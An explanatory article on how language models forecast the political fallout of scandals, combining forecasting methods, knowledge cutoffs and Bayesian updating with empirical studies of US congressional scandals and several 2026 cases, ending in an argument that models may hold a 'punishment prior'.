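# How Language Models Predict the Effect of Scandals on Politicians

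## What the question means and how a model arrives at an answer

Language models are programs that developers train on very large collections of text and then train further to answer questions. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. People ask them about political scandals, such as whether a minister can survive a report about her expenses or whether a senator lost his seat over an affair. The models may predict that wrongdoing will end careers more often than it does, and they may repeat that prediction even when the facts contradict it.

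In an invented case, prosecutors charge a state legislator with taking bribes on December 1, and a user asks a model whether the legislator will still hold the seat on June 1. Researchers call this judgmental forecasting. In its usual form, as described in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026), the forecaster gives a probability for a yes-or-no question whose answer is unknown now and will be known for certain later. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) also gives each question a forecast date, after which no information may enter, and a resolution rule, which names the source that settles the outcome. For the legislator, that source could be the chamber's official membership list on June 1. Without such a rule, people could disagree about whether a legislator who has announced a resignation effective in July still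 holds the seat.

### Memory, news, or both

A model can answer from parametric memory alone, meaning what it learned in training and can state without any document. Its training text probably has nothing on the December charges, but it does include accounts of earlier scandals, novels, films and opinion columns about scandals, and perhaps a few facts about the legislator's party and district. The model draws on all this to produce a number, which does not show how much of it reflects counted cases and how much reflects how such stories usually go. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, tested models in this condition by giving them only the wording of 3,000 questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on events.

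The alternative is to put news into the model's context, the text it has available while answering. A user can paste in articles, or the model can run searches itself. The prompt printed in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), for example, contains the question, some background, the resolution criteria, summaries of news articles, and an instruction to reason before giving a probability. A model given news nearly always relies on parametric memory as well. The articles may report that party leaders are standing by the legislator, but they rarely mention how often such support lasts, so the model has to fill that in from training.

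Wang and colleagues put 287 questions to eight models in four conditions: with no tools, with a news archive, with filtered web search, and with both. Every model was more accurate overall in each condition that let it look things up. With news, the models went from doing worse than a flat answer of 50% to doing better on 41 questions, but from better to worse on 11. In some of the failures that Wang and colleagues traced, the model gave more weight to a specific but unofficial report than to a newer official statement. Most of the 11 questions concerned finance, so the finding may not apply to politics, but scandals tend to produce a similar mix of anonymous reports that a resignation is imminent and denials from the politician.

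### The knowledge cutoff

A model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which its training text contains little or nothing. Developers publish these dates. The page for OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives April 30, 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives June 2026 for a model released on September 1, and defines a "reliable" cutoff as the date through which the model's knowledge is most extensive and reliable.

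A model's knowledge ends less sharply than a single cutoff date suggests. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) gives that model's cutoff as March 2026 but warns that its knowledge of some domains may stop at January 2025. *Dated Data* (2024) distinguished the cutoff a developer reports from the effective one, and attributed the gap partly to web crawls that contain a lot of text older than the crawl. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) measured the effective cutoff by asking models 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025 and looking for sudden drops in accuracy. On a scale from 0 to 2, Claude Sonnet 4, whose declared cutoff was January 2025, averaged 1.25 for events up to February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 afterwards. The average for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B fell from 0.72 to 0.19 at September 2023, ten months before its declared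 cutoff. It declined to answer only about a third of the questions about later events and got most of the rest wrong.

How a model can answer the bribery question depends on its training cutoff. Suppose its training text ends in June 2026 and it has no access to news. If prosecutors brought the charges in January and the legislator resigned in March, the model may recall the resignation. If the charges came in May and the resignation in August, the training text covers the charges but not the resignation. If both happened that autumn, the text includes at most the legislator's earlier record. A state legislator's departure also gets little coverage, so it may be missing from the training text even when it happened well before the cutoff.

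### Forecasting, reporting and judging

Similarly worded questions can set a model three different tasks. *Forecasting* means estimating the probability of an outcome that is still open, as in "Will the legislator hold the seat on June 1?" *Reporting* means stating what has already happened, as in "Did the legislator resign?" *Judging* means saying what ought to happen, as in "Should the legislator resign?" Readers can check a forecast once the date has passed and a report against a document, but neither method settles a judgment. A model that answers "yes" to the last question is expressing a standard of conduct, and someone who holds the same standard may still be quite sure that the legislator will stay.

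Forecasting and reporting are easy to confuse near a model's training cutoff. Someone who tests a model on a scandal from 2024 may think they are measuring its ability to forecast when it is recalling the result, so Wang and colleagues require forecast dates later than the training cutoffs of the models they test. Ordinary users probably more often mistake a guess for a report. They ask what happened to a politician after the cutoff, and the model produces a guess in the past tense.

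Anthropic addresses this case in the standing instructions it publishes for its Claude models. When asked a question such as who currently holds an office, the model should give its latest information from before the cutoff, note that this may be outdated, and suggest web search. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the published text applies in some chats with web search turned off. The software developer Simon Willison explains that the instructions for Claude 4.6 had to state that Donald Trump was president. Without that line, he writes, the model denied that Trump was president because it had an early cutoff and had learned about his false claim to have won the 2020 election.

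A user who asks "Can he survive this?" may want the odds or may want the model to condemn the politician. Under Anthropic's instructions, the model describes what a politician has said and done when asked for information, and sets out the arguments for and against only when asked for a judgment. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol declined a few questions, mostly political ones, so their scores leave out some of the cases that matter here.

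### What counts as punishment

"Punishment" can mean any of several outcomes, and a forecast of one is not a forecast of another:

- **Resignation:** the politician leaves office before the term ends.
- **Withdrawal:** the politician drops out of a race or decides not to run again, often while serving out the term.
- **A lost primary:** the party's own voters choose someone else as their candidate.
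- **A lost general election:** the politician keeps the nomination and loses to an opponent.
- **Lost vote share:** the politician gets fewer votes than would have been likely without the scandal, and may win anyway.
- **Conviction:** a court finds the politician guilty, which can come long after a resignation, or while the politician is still in office.

The question about June 1 covers a resignation but not a withdrawal from next year's race, and it covers an election defeat only if a new term begins before June. It also covers some departures that aren't punishment, such as a legislator leaving for a better job. *Survival* therefore has to be defined as remaining in office, or remaining in the race, for a stated number of months after the scandal breaks. The *base rate* is the share of comparable past cases in which the outcome occurred. It has to match the outcome being predicted, because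 a base rate for resignations is no guide to lost votes.

### Prior, evidence and updating

*BASIL* (2025) breaks a belief that changes with new information into three parts. The *prior* is the probability before the new information. The *evidence* counts through its likelihood, meaning how probable it would be if the outcome were going to happen and how probable if not. The *posterior* is the probability afterwards, and Bayes' rule fixes what it should be. The rule is simplest with odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not:

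posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose a third of legislators in this position leave office within six months, so the prior odds of leaving are 1 to 2, or 0.5. The party's leaders then declare their support. Suppose they are four times as likely to do this for a legislator who will survive as for one who will leave. The likelihood ratio for leaving is ¼, so the posterior odds are 0.5 × ¼ = 0.125, and the probability of leaving is 0.125 / 1.125, or about 11%.

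Counting legislators gives the same result. Of 300 such legislators, 100 leave and 200 stay. If leaders back 20% of those who leave and 80% of those who stay, they back 20 who leave and 160 who stay. So 20 of the 180 legislators they back, or 11%, leave.

Suppose a model starts at 70% because it associates bribery charges with the end of careers. Its prior odds are 0.7 / 0.3 = 2.33. It correctly divides these odds by four to account for the leaders' support and gets 0.58, a probability of about 37%. A second model starts at the correct one third but doesn't use the leaders' support, so it stays at 33%.

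| Starting probability of leaving | Effect of the leaders' support on the odds | Final forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 33% | divides them by 4 (correct) | 11% |
| 70% | divides them by 4 (correct) | 37% |
| 33% | none | 33% |
| 50% | divides them by 2 | 33% |

Someone who sees only a final forecast of 33% or 37% can tell, at best, that it is too high, but not whether the model started from a bad prior, neglected good evidence, or did some of each. These errors need different remedies. A better base rate would help the model that started at 70%, but not the one that stayed at 33%, which already has one.

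Asking a model for a forecast before it sees the evidence helps show how much the evidence changed its estimate, such as whether it fell from 70% to 37% or stayed at 33%. But this doesn't show how much later evidence would change the estimate. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, separate what a belief predicts from its weight, the amount of new evidence it is worth. One head in two coin tosses and twenty heads in forty both put the chance of another head at 50%, but one more head should move the first estimate to 60% and the second only to 51%. Across nine models, a written-out record of 64 tosses carried the weight of 20 to 53 tosses, while a summary of the same record carried the weight of 9 to 151. If this holds outside coin tosses, a model that reads "20 of 60 comparable legislators left" may respond to later news quite differently from one that reads the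 sixty cases.

It is also unsafe to assume that models apply Bayes' rule without help. *From Evidence to Belief* (Kim, Kim and Thorne, 2025) found that models followed it fairly well when the evidence was true, but not consistently with other kinds of evidence. *CogBias* (2026) reviews work on base-rate neglect, the tendency to ignore the prior after seeing a vivid detail. Psychologists described this tendency in people in the 1970s, and researchers later reported it in GPT-4. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) measured how much of a model's initial preference between two answers remained after it saw evidence. On a scale where 1 means the preference kept its full weight, nine models kept between 0.20 and 0.65. Gemma-4-E4B kept 0.60 when the evidence came in a user's sentence and nothing when it came as the output of a tool. These errors give the prior too little weight,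 the opposite of the error in the example, where the evidence goes unused. A model that discards its prior this readily could start out expecting punishment but show little sign of that expectation after reading the news.

Some developers use a formula for the multiplication instead of leaving it to the model. In one variant of the forecasting system in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), a model rates from 0 to 10 how typical each new piece of evidence would look if the event were going to happen, and if it were not. The formula then uses these ratings to update the probability. The ratings only stand in for true likelihoods, but people can inspect the prior and the model's reading of the evidence separately.

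### Two ways to score a forecast

*Signed error* is the forecast probability minus the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. With leaving office as the event, a positive average means that the model expected more departures than occurred. Suppose a model gives 70% for each of three legislators and one of them leaves:

average signed error = (0.70 + 0.70 − 0.30) / 3 = +0.37

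The *Brier score* squares each of these errors before averaging, so lower is better:

Brier score = (0.70² + 0.70² + 0.30²) / 3 = 0.36

A forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25, and one who gives the base rate of one third for all three legislators scores 0.22, so the base rate is harder to beat. In the question-only test by Li and colleagues, four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192 on questions that resolved after June 2025, while a constant forecast at the base rate scored 0.216, so the models' knowledge of each particular question improved their scores by about 0.03.

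Squaring removes the direction of an error. With the same three legislators, a model that gives 60% each time and a model that gives 7% each time both score 0.29, although the first predicts far too many departures (+0.27) and the second far too few (−0.26). Any claim that models overestimate punishment therefore has to rest on signed error. But signed error doesn't show why a forecast is wrong. In the example, 11% of legislators whose leaders support them leave, so the model that started at 70% averages +0.26 and the model that neglected the support averages +0.22. Both appear to overestimate punishment, and a thousand more forecasts of the same kind would not show that they do so for different reasons.

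## What scandals do to political careers

A starting probability of 70% that a legislator facing bribery charges will leave office is too high if comparable legislators have left less often than that. The most detailed counts are for the US Congress, where about a third of representatives and more than half of senators involved in scandals failed to win another term. A 50% forecast would therefore be too high for representatives and slightly too low for senators.

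### Survival in the House and Senate

Scott Basinger, a political scientist at the University of Houston, compiled lists of congressional scandals between 1990 and 2010, 142 of them in the House of Representatives and 31 in the Senate. Corruption and other financial misconduct made up more than half. Sex scandals and misuses of political power, such as campaign finance violations, each accounted for just under a fifth, and the remaining tenth ranged from drunk driving to trespassing. He compared the members involved with colleagues who had no scandal:

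| | House, scandal | House, no scandal | Senate, scandal | Senate, no scandal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Won another term | 67% | 88% | 42% | 70% |
| Did not win another term | 33% | 12% | 58% | 30% |
| Average change in margin of victory, in points | −4.3 | +1.7 | −8.6 | +1.9 |

Of representatives involved in a scandal, 33% failed to return, compared with 12% of those without one. The scandal can explain at most the 21-point difference, and perhaps less, because members who get into scandals may differ from their colleagues in other ways. A forecast of whether a representative will win another term after a scandal should therefore start near 67%. The probability that the scandal itself will end her career should be lower than 33%, since some of those departures would have happened anyway.

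The Senate figures come from only 31 scandals. If those scandals were independent, sampling error alone would put the true survival rate anywhere from about 25% to 60%. The same calculation gives about 59% to 75% for the House.

The change in margin is a member's lead in the election after the scandal minus their lead in the election before it. Representative Steve LaTourette of Ohio won by 48 points in 2002. In 2003 the public learned that he had had an affair with his chief of staff, and in 2004 he won by 26 points. That 22-point drop is far larger than average. Results varied widely, and 37% of the scandal-hit representatives in this comparison did no worse than before.

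House members involved in a scandal were more than twice as likely as other members to lose a general election. But for every one who lost a general election, more than two had already resigned, retired or lost a primary. Basinger found no sign that scandals attract stronger opponents. About 16% of House incumbents faced a challenger who had already held elected office, whether or not the incumbent had a scandal.

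These rates don't apply directly to the question about the state legislator on June 1. Basinger's period runs to the next election, and fewer politicians will have left after six months. But criminal charges are more serious than many of the scandals on his lists. He also combined resignations with retirements and primary defeats, so his totals don't show how many politicians resigned.

Scandals may also hold back the careers of members who stay in office. LegBranch's *Do members of Congress suffer the consequences of scandal?* describes a study of the House from the 101st to the 112th Congress, roughly 1989 to 2012, covering 253 cases in which a member was in a scandal during a given term. About two-thirds of members in scandals returned after the next election, much as Basinger found for nearly the same years. The researchers compared each member's term before the scandal with the term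 after it. Members without scandals typically became more effective at passing bills, better connected to colleagues and more likely to hold a leadership post or a seat on a powerful committee. Members with scandals did not consistently make these gains, and some of the gap remained two terms later. The effect was modest, and a forecast question about whether members keep their seats would not capture it.

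### Votes, donations and news coverage

In the podcast episode *Why scandals don't add up to damage candidates*, Brian Hamel of Louisiana State University told Grossmann (2023) how he and Michael Miller of Barnard College studied about 100 House scandals from 1980 to 2010. They searched newspaper archives for the first report of each scandal and counted New York Times coverage over the following 30 days. Then they compared each member involved in a scandal with others of the same party who had similar seniority, ideology and support in the previous election.

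On average, members involved in a scandal lost about four percentage points of the vote. Those whose scandals the Times covered lost about eight points, while Hamel and Miller detected no loss for those whose scandals got no coverage. Coverage may explain some of this difference, since voters can't punish what they haven't heard about. But newspapers also choose to cover the worst cases, so part of the eight points probably reflects the seriousness of the conduct.

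Basinger's numbers look larger because he measured margins. In a two-candidate race, each point of vote share that moves from one candidate to the other changes the margin by two points. His six-point difference for the House therefore equals about three points of vote share, close to Hamel and Miller's four. Losses of this size rarely unseat a member from a safe district, and according to Hamel, most politicians who run again after a scandal win.

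Donations, by contrast, rose after a scandal. Federal records date each contribution above a certain size, so Hamel and Miller could compare a member's fundraising before and after the first report. The increase was about 35%, and about 60% when the press covered the scandal. Most of the individual donors lived outside the district. Hamel thinks they wanted to protect their party's seat more than the member.

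Hamel and Miller found the loss of votes only up to 1994 and the rise in donations only afterwards. Hamel links this change to closer competition for control of the House, which gives partisans more reason to stand by a flawed member. The two compared these periods only after a peer reviewer's comments. Splitting about 100 scandals this way leaves few in each period, so they could have missed a small loss of votes after 1994.

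Hamel and Miller's result is also hard to reconcile with Basinger's, since most of the elections he studied took place after 1994 and he still found a penalty. The difference may arise because his data include the House Bank scandal of 1991–92, which involved dozens of members at once, or because Hamel and Miller matched each member with similar colleagues, while Basinger compared averages. A forecaster estimating how many votes a scandal loses a politician today has to choose between about three points and none, and the data in both studies end in 2010.

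Mandi Bates Bailey and Steven Nawara found that scandals can hurt a candidate, but that several hurt no more than one. Bailey's explanation is that voters can take in only so much about a candidate. If so, a model that lowers a politician's chances a little further with each new article would underestimate them.

### What voters say and how they vote

Researchers have also run experiments on how corruption affects votes, and the results depend heavily on the kind of experiment. *Corruption Information and Vote Share* (Incerti, 2020) is a meta-analysis of these experiments. In field experiments, researchers give real voters information about real politicians before an election and compare their behavior with that of uninformed voters. Corrupt candidates lost zero percentage points on average. In survey experiments, people read a description of an imaginary politician, which mentions corruption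 for a random subset of them, and say whether they would vote for that person. Corrupt candidates lost about 32 points in these experiments.

A loss of 32 points would cut a candidate's vote share from 60% to 28%. Incerti attributes much of this effect to the survey setting. Respondents tend to give answers that reflect well on them (social desirability bias), and few want to tell an interviewer that they would vote for a corrupt politician. Rejecting an imaginary mayor also has no consequences, whereas a real voter who rejects a corrupt incumbent may have to accept a representative from the other party, with different policies on taxes or abortion.

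Some survey experiments try to include this trade-off. In a conjoint experiment, respondents choose between two invented candidates who differ in several respects, such as party, policies and record. Researchers usually report the average effect of one trait across all combinations. That average includes many contests that would be easy to decide and seldom occur, so Incerti suggests looking instead at realistic combinations, such as a corrupt candidate from the respondent's own party against an honest one from the other party.

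Field experiments may also find zero effect because the information is weak or because the people assigned to receive it never read it. In an experiment in twelve Mexican municipalities, summarized in EGAP's *Brief 17*, voters in some precincts got a leaflet about corruption in the use of a public fund called FISM, others got a leaflet about the fund that didn't mention the corruption, and a third group got nothing. Only 10% of voters had heard of the fund beforehand. A leaflet about an unfamiliar fund is a much weaker treatment than weeks of television coverage of a governor's arrest.

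Dunning, Grossman and colleagues (2019), in *Voter information campaigns and political accountability*, ran a more tightly coordinated test. Research teams planned seven field experiments and completed six, two in Uganda and one each in Benin, Brazil, Burkina Faso and Mexico. The seventh, on politicians' criminal records in India, was not completed. The teams registered their hypotheses and methods before collecting data and committed to publishing whatever they found, which guards against publishing only striking results.

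Researchers gave individual voters factual information about incumbents by flyer, text message or video within two months of an election. In most of the studies, they first asked voters what they believed about the incumbent's performance, so that they could separate bad news (information worse than a voter expected) from good news. After the election, they asked voters how they had voted.

Support for the incumbent was 0.36 percentage points higher among voters who received bad news than among comparable voters who received none. The 95% confidence interval ran from −2.80 to +3.51, so the difference is indistinguishable from no effect. With 24,007 observations, the experiments had an 80% chance of detecting a change in the votes of about 5 people in 100. They could easily have missed a loss of two points, but a loss of 32 points is far outside the interval. Voters did have something to learn,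 because their earlier beliefs about incumbents were almost uncorrelated with the incumbents' actual performance.

Only about half of the six studies concerned anything like wrongdoing. The Brazilian, Mexican and second Ugandan studies covered irregular spending or malfeasance, while the others covered matters such as attendance in parliament and the quality of public services. Incerti also cites several of the same trials, so the two meta-analyses aren't fully independent evidence.

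Other research outside the United States has found that voters punish politicians. Studies in Italy, Brazil and Mexico found that revelations of wrongdoing reduced support for incumbents, and in some experiments in India and Uganda, performance scorecards reduced votes for officials who did badly. Voters can also respond by staying home, since those who learn that the mayor steals may assume that the challenger would too.

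The loss from a nationally reported scandal in the United States probably lies between the experimental extremes, as do the estimates of three to eight points from actual House elections. People who say they would never vote for a corrupt politician may be sincere, but their answers are poor evidence about elections. A language model that accurately imitates survey respondents would reproduce the 32-point loss implied by their answers.

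None of the foreign results includes a survival rate comparable to Basinger's, so they provide no base rate for questions about, say, a British minister, whom a prime minister can dismiss without a vote and who then usually keeps a seat in Parliament. The party leaders who decide such cases may be harsher than voters. In his research on corruption in Italy, Hamel found leaders much more willing than voters to punish politicians in scandals, partly because leaders worry that one member's scandal will hurt the rest of the party.

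### Who drops out of the figures

All estimates of votes lost to scandals leave out politicians who resign before the election or decide not to run, and these are probably the ones who expected to do badly. The remaining candidates have safe seats, loyal supporters or relatively mild scandals. Their results therefore tend to understate how many votes the whole group would have lost.

By Basinger's rates, 33 of every 100 representatives hit by a scandal don't win another term. Early departures are more than twice as common as general-election defeats, so at least 22 of the 33 leave before the general election and at most 11 lose it. That leaves at most 78 on the ballot in November, and the 67 who win are at least 86% of them. A model trained on the statement that most scandal-hit incumbents win the general election if they reach it could easily, and wrongly, apply it to a representative who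 hasn't yet decided whether to run.

Only some misconduct becomes a scandal. The House study that LegBranch describes identified its cases through media coverage, and misconduct that nobody reports appears in none of these datasets. The share of misconduct that is punished must therefore be lower than the share of scandals that is, perhaps much lower. A scandal's effect also depends on when the public learns of the misconduct. George Santos won a House seat in New York in 2022 before the public learned that he had made up much of his life story. In April 2023, Hamel told Grossmann that everyone had expected Santos to resign. Santos refused, and the House expelled him that December, so a forecasting question about whether he would resign would have resolved as "no".

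The scandals that people ask models about are a further selection, and it isn't clear whether politicians survive them more or less often than other scandals. Most have national coverage, and such scandals are more serious than average, but they are also scandals in which the politician hasn't yet quit. In 2011 Representative Chris Lee of New York resigned on the day a website published a shirtless photograph he had sent to someone he met on Craigslist, so nobody had time to ask whether he would survive. When a politician stays on for months, people keep asking that question for months, so a set of forecasting questions could contain a larger share of survivors than a list of scandals does.

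### Four cases from 2026

Two House members facing scandals resigned in April 2026, before either case reached that year's midterm election, according to Michigan Public's *What does it mean if political scandals matter less?* (2026), an NPR story. Eric Swalwell, a California Democrat, left after allegations of sexual assault and misconduct, which he denies. Tony Gonzales, a Texas Republican, left while facing a possible expulsion vote and an ethics investigation over an affair with a former staff member, which he admitted. The allegations about the affair were already public when he failed to win the March primary outright and had to go to a runoff. He ended his re-election bid before he resigned.

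Graham Platner, a Democrat running for the Senate in Maine, lasted longer. In October 2025 reporters found old online posts in which he endorsed political violence. He also faced criticism over a tattoo of a symbol used by the Nazi SS, and said he hadn't known what it meant. By March he clearly led Governor Janet Mills in the polls, and she suspended her campaign at the end of April. A month later, news outlets reported that he had exchanged sexual messages with other women while married. He won the primary on June 9 with 72% of the vote.

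That victory is weaker evidence that voters forgave Platner than it looks, because Democratic voters had no major alternative by the time the messages became public. He did keep his lead through the first controversies, when he still had a serious opponent. In July a former girlfriend accused him of rape, which he denies. The state party and several elected Democrats withdrew their endorsements, and he suspended his campaign on July 8, according to Roll Call's *Platner, accused of sexual assault, suspends Senate campaign* (2026). As in Hamel's Italian research, the party acted when voters had not, and it may have benefited. Its replacement candidate, Troy Jackson, beat the Republican incumbent, Susan Collins, by almost six points.

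In early June, a forecaster should have thought it very likely that Platner would still be the nominee at the end of that month. By the end of July he no longer was, because of an allegation that wasn't public in early June. An 85% forecast that he would still be the nominee at the end of July would not have been foolish, and one bad result is little evidence of a forecaster's skill.

Ken Paxton, the attorney general of Texas, is the hardest case to interpret. The Texas House impeached him in 2023 over claims that he used his office to help a property developer, and the state Senate acquitted him. His wife later filed for divorce, citing adultery. Paxton denied the impeachment charges and didn't dispute the claims in the divorce filing, according to *James Talarico beats Ken Paxton in Texas Democratic breakthrough* (Radcliffe, 2026). In May he beat the sitting senator, John Cornyn, in a runoff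 for the Republican nomination, with 64% of the vote and an endorsement from President Trump.

In November Paxton lost the general election to the Democrat, James Talarico, by 55.1% to 43%, in a state that Trump had carried by 13.7 points two years earlier, as reported by Radcliffe (2026), in *How Texas turned against Ken Paxton*. It looks like a punishment that voters had merely postponed. But every other Republican running statewide in Texas lost too, according to Klibanoff (2026), in *Democrats seize power in Texas, ending decades of GOP dominance*. Five of the contests compare as follows:

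| Office | Republican candidate | Share of the vote | Margin of defeat, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| US senator | Ken Paxton | 43.0% | 12.1 |
| Governor | Greg Abbott | 45.7% | 7.1 |
| Attorney general | Mayes Middleton | 45.9% | 6.4 |
| Lieutenant governor | Dan Patrick | 45.6% | 6.1 |
| Comptroller | Don Huffines | 46.2% | 5.1 |

Paxton's share of the vote was about three points lower than the others', and his margin was five to seven points worse. That is close to Basinger's average for the House, though that may be a coincidence. If the scandals accounted for the whole difference, they only made his defeat larger, since a Republican who did as well as the comptroller candidate would still have lost the Senate race by five points. When Paxton won re-election as attorney general in 2022, before the impeachment, his margin was only about one point worse than Abbott's.

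The comparison could overstate or understate the damage. Talarico had a national profile and very large donations, and he may have been a stronger candidate than the other Democrats, which would explain some of the difference. But Paxton may have hurt the whole ticket by keeping Republicans at home, in which case comparing his race with the others understates the damage. Birenbaum and Mahajan (2026), in *Texas Republicans point fingers after Democratic midterm sweep*, describe Republicans as blaming Trump, Paxton and one another for the losses.

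Many other factors also moved votes. *Texas General Election 2026* (2026), a late October poll of 2,141 likely voters, found that 54% disapproved of Trump's performance as president and 49% called the economy poor. Radcliffe also points to anger over immigration raids and to years of population growth that had made the state younger and more suburban. Democrats were gaining in other states too. In Maine, they won the Senate seat and took the governorship by 16 points.

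The polls also suggest that voters often support a candidate they disapprove of. *Texas 2026* (Adams and Jones, 2026) surveyed 2,000 likely voters in the second half of October. Although 57% viewed Paxton unfavorably, 88% of Republicans planned to vote for him, and only 8% planned to vote for Talarico. The survey had Paxton trailing Talarico by two points and Abbott leading his own opponent by three. On election day both men's margins were about ten points worse than in the survey, but the five-point gap between them was exactly as the survey had found.

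*Texas Senate Race* (Henderson, 2026) reports that about two-thirds of voters in another survey, the AP Voter Poll, said Paxton lacked the right character to be a senator. If only a third thought he had the right character and 43% voted for him, then roughly a fifth of his own voters either doubted his character or had no opinion of it. A model that predicts most voters will reject a candidate whenever most think he is unfit would have been right about this election, but it would not have accounted for these supporters.

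This makes the race a poor test of whether a model overestimates how much voters punish scandal. If one model gave Paxton a 75% chance of losing because scandals end careers, and another gave him the same chance because Trump was unpopular and Republicans were losing ground everywhere, both would get the same good score. Abbott's race would distinguish them, since only the second model would have predicted serious trouble for a governor who had never been impeached.

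### The story that scandals no longer matter

Within five months of NPR citing Platner and Paxton as evidence that scandals no longer ended campaigns as they once had, neither man had a path to the Senate. The NPR story, which Michigan Public carried, appeared on June 8, the day before the Maine primary. It contrasted the two men with Gary Hart, who dropped out of a presidential race over an affair, and with Chris Lee.

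Brandon Rottinghaus, a political scientist at the University of Houston, supports this argument. He studied scandals dating back to 1972 and later built a dataset of more than 800. In his 2025 book, *Scandal: Why Politicians Survive Controversy in a Partisan Era*, and in the NPR story, he argues that politicians are now more likely to survive scandals because of changing norms, party loyalty, polarization and distrust of the press. He says politicians have learned to "dig in, blame your opponents and hold on tight." Trump and the Republican Party raised nearly $53 million in the day after a jury convicted Trump in 2024, which fits Hamel and Miller's finding about donors.

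"More likely to survive" means that the survival rate has risen, but people easily take it to mean that scandals no longer matter. Suppose, for illustration, that survival in the House had risen from 67% to 80% since Basinger's period. Rottinghaus would be right, but one in five representatives involved in a scandal would still be gone after the next election. Hamel and Miller's finding of no lost votes after 1994 is also consistent with this, because it covers only members who ran again. A party leader or an ethics committee can end a career without changing anyone's vote.

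Comparing two famous cases doesn't establish whether refusing to resign helps a politician survive a scandal. Senator Al Franken of Minnesota resigned under pressure from fellow Democrats after allegations of sexual misconduct in 2017. Governor Ralph Northam of Virginia refused to resign in 2019 over a racist photograph in his medical school yearbook, and served out his term. Nobody knows whether Franken could have kept his seat by waiting, and the two men faced different accusations in different offices. Commentators nevertheless cite Northam as proof that waiting works.

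Coverage of Paxton changed again after the election. *Ken Paxton's Teflon-esque run ends in loss to James Talarico* (Klibanoff, 2026) presents his defeat as the end of a long run of survived scandals. A model would learn a story of survival from text written in June and a story of downfall from text written in December, and both stories leave out the governor, who lost on the same night as Paxton.

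Swalwell, Gonzales, Platner and Paxton all ended the year without the office they held or sought, but it would be just as wrong to infer a departure rate of 100% from their cases, which are well known because they were dramatic. A representative who misused office funds, got a week of local coverage and was reelected by a slightly smaller margin would be in Basinger's 67%, but few people outside the district would hear about it.

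## The expectation that wrongdoing is punished

In the bribery example, the model may have started at 70% instead of one third because it expected wrongdoing to be punished, as it usually is in stories. Another possible explanation is that it overestimates the chance of any event it is asked about. To distinguish between these explanations, a definition of the expectation has to specify which forecasts are too high, as well as by how much.

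### A definition

The definition starts from the gap between a forecast and the base rate:

excess = model's probability of punishment − base rate in comparable cases

A model has a *punishment prior* if its excess is positive on average and grows with how blameworthy the act is, but not with the circumstances that predict removal. Those circumstances include the strength of the evidence, the attitude of party leaders and the safety of the seat.

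Suppose that 33% of legislators leave office after a bribery charge and 10% leave after using office staff for campaign errands. A model that predicts 70% and 12% overestimates by 37 points for bribery and 2 for the errands, which fits a punishment prior. A model that predicts 53% and 30% is 20 points too high on both, which looks more like general pessimism about politicians in trouble. More politicians may well lose their jobs over graver acts, but the base rates already reflect that, so a model isn't wrong merely because it predicts a higher number for bribery.

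The last part of the definition excludes models whose errors come from handling the circumstances incorrectly. For example, the predictions of the model that ignored party leaders' support were too high for legislators whose leaders backed them and too low for the rest, regardless of what the legislators had done.

The definition is hard to apply. Basinger's list has 142 House scandals, and sorting them by just four yes-or-no circumstances would leave an average of about nine per group, too few for a reliable base rate. High base rates also limit how large the excess can be. If 90% of politicians leave after a certain kind of act, the excess can't be more than 10 points, so a model with a strong punishment prior could show its smallest excess on the most serious acts. Comparing odds instead of percentages reduces this problem.

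### Belief in a just world

Psychologists have studied a similar expectation in people since Melvin Lerner's experiments in the 1960s, which Hune-Brown describes in *The Monstrous Cruelty of a Just World*. Participants watched a woman, played by a graduate student, who appeared to receive stronger and stronger electric shocks for wrong answers. Most participants stopped the shocks when Lerner allowed it. Those who couldn't stop them began to think badly of her, and the less money they believed she was getting, the more they disliked her. Lerner concluded that people hold a *belief in a just world*, in which everyone gets what they deserve, and that they will find fault with a victim to protect that belief.

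*Belief in a Just What?* explains Lerner's view that people need to believe in a just world. If they thought good and bad fortune fell at random, they would find it hard to pursue long-term goals or live with the suffering around them, so they reinterpret injustices. A language model could overestimate resignations without having this need, simply because it learned from text by people who overestimate them or from text in which resignations are unusually common. Finding a punishment prior in a model's forecasts therefore wouldn't show that the model finds injustice hard to bear.

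"Belief" can still be a useful word for the pattern. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, 2026) uses it in a functional sense, where a model believes something to the extent that treating the model as a believer helps explain and predict what it does.

In psychology, *Maternal belief in a just world and moral commentary* distinguishes the belief that a present misfortune results from past wrongdoing (immanent justice) from the belief that future good fortune will make up for an unjust loss (ultimate justice). A punishment prior leads a model to predict punishment from a known misdeed. This is a separate mistake from inferring a misdeed from a misfortune, as in immanent justice, and a model could make either one without the other.

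Models don't describe the world as just when researchers ask them directly. In a multiple-choice question, Lopez-Sola and colleagues asked eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, whether political and economic systems are generally fair, systematically unfair, or show no pattern in how they distribute power and resources. All eight chose systematically unfair. On a separate questionnaire, the models on average rated the world as less good and less safe than a sample of 5,171 adults did.

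These answers are evidence against a stated belief in a just world, but they reveal little about forecasts of resignations. The question was about the distribution of power, and someone can think power is unfairly distributed and still expect officials who get caught to lose office. Crime dramas often combine the two ideas. Bilandzic, Schnell and Sukalla (2019) point out in *The Cultivation of Idealistic Moral Expectations* that the world on television is full of assaults and lies, yet good tends to win in the end.

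### Why a model might acquire the prior

The argument that models would acquire a punishment prior has four premises:

1. Written accounts over-represent scandals that ended in a fall.
2. Fiction and commentary tend to close with deserved outcomes.
3. Models learn the frequencies of text.
4. Training as an assistant may reward morally tidy answers.

The third premise can explain the prior only if at least one of the first two is also true, because learning the frequencies of text does no harm if the text is representative. The fourth could produce the prior on its own.

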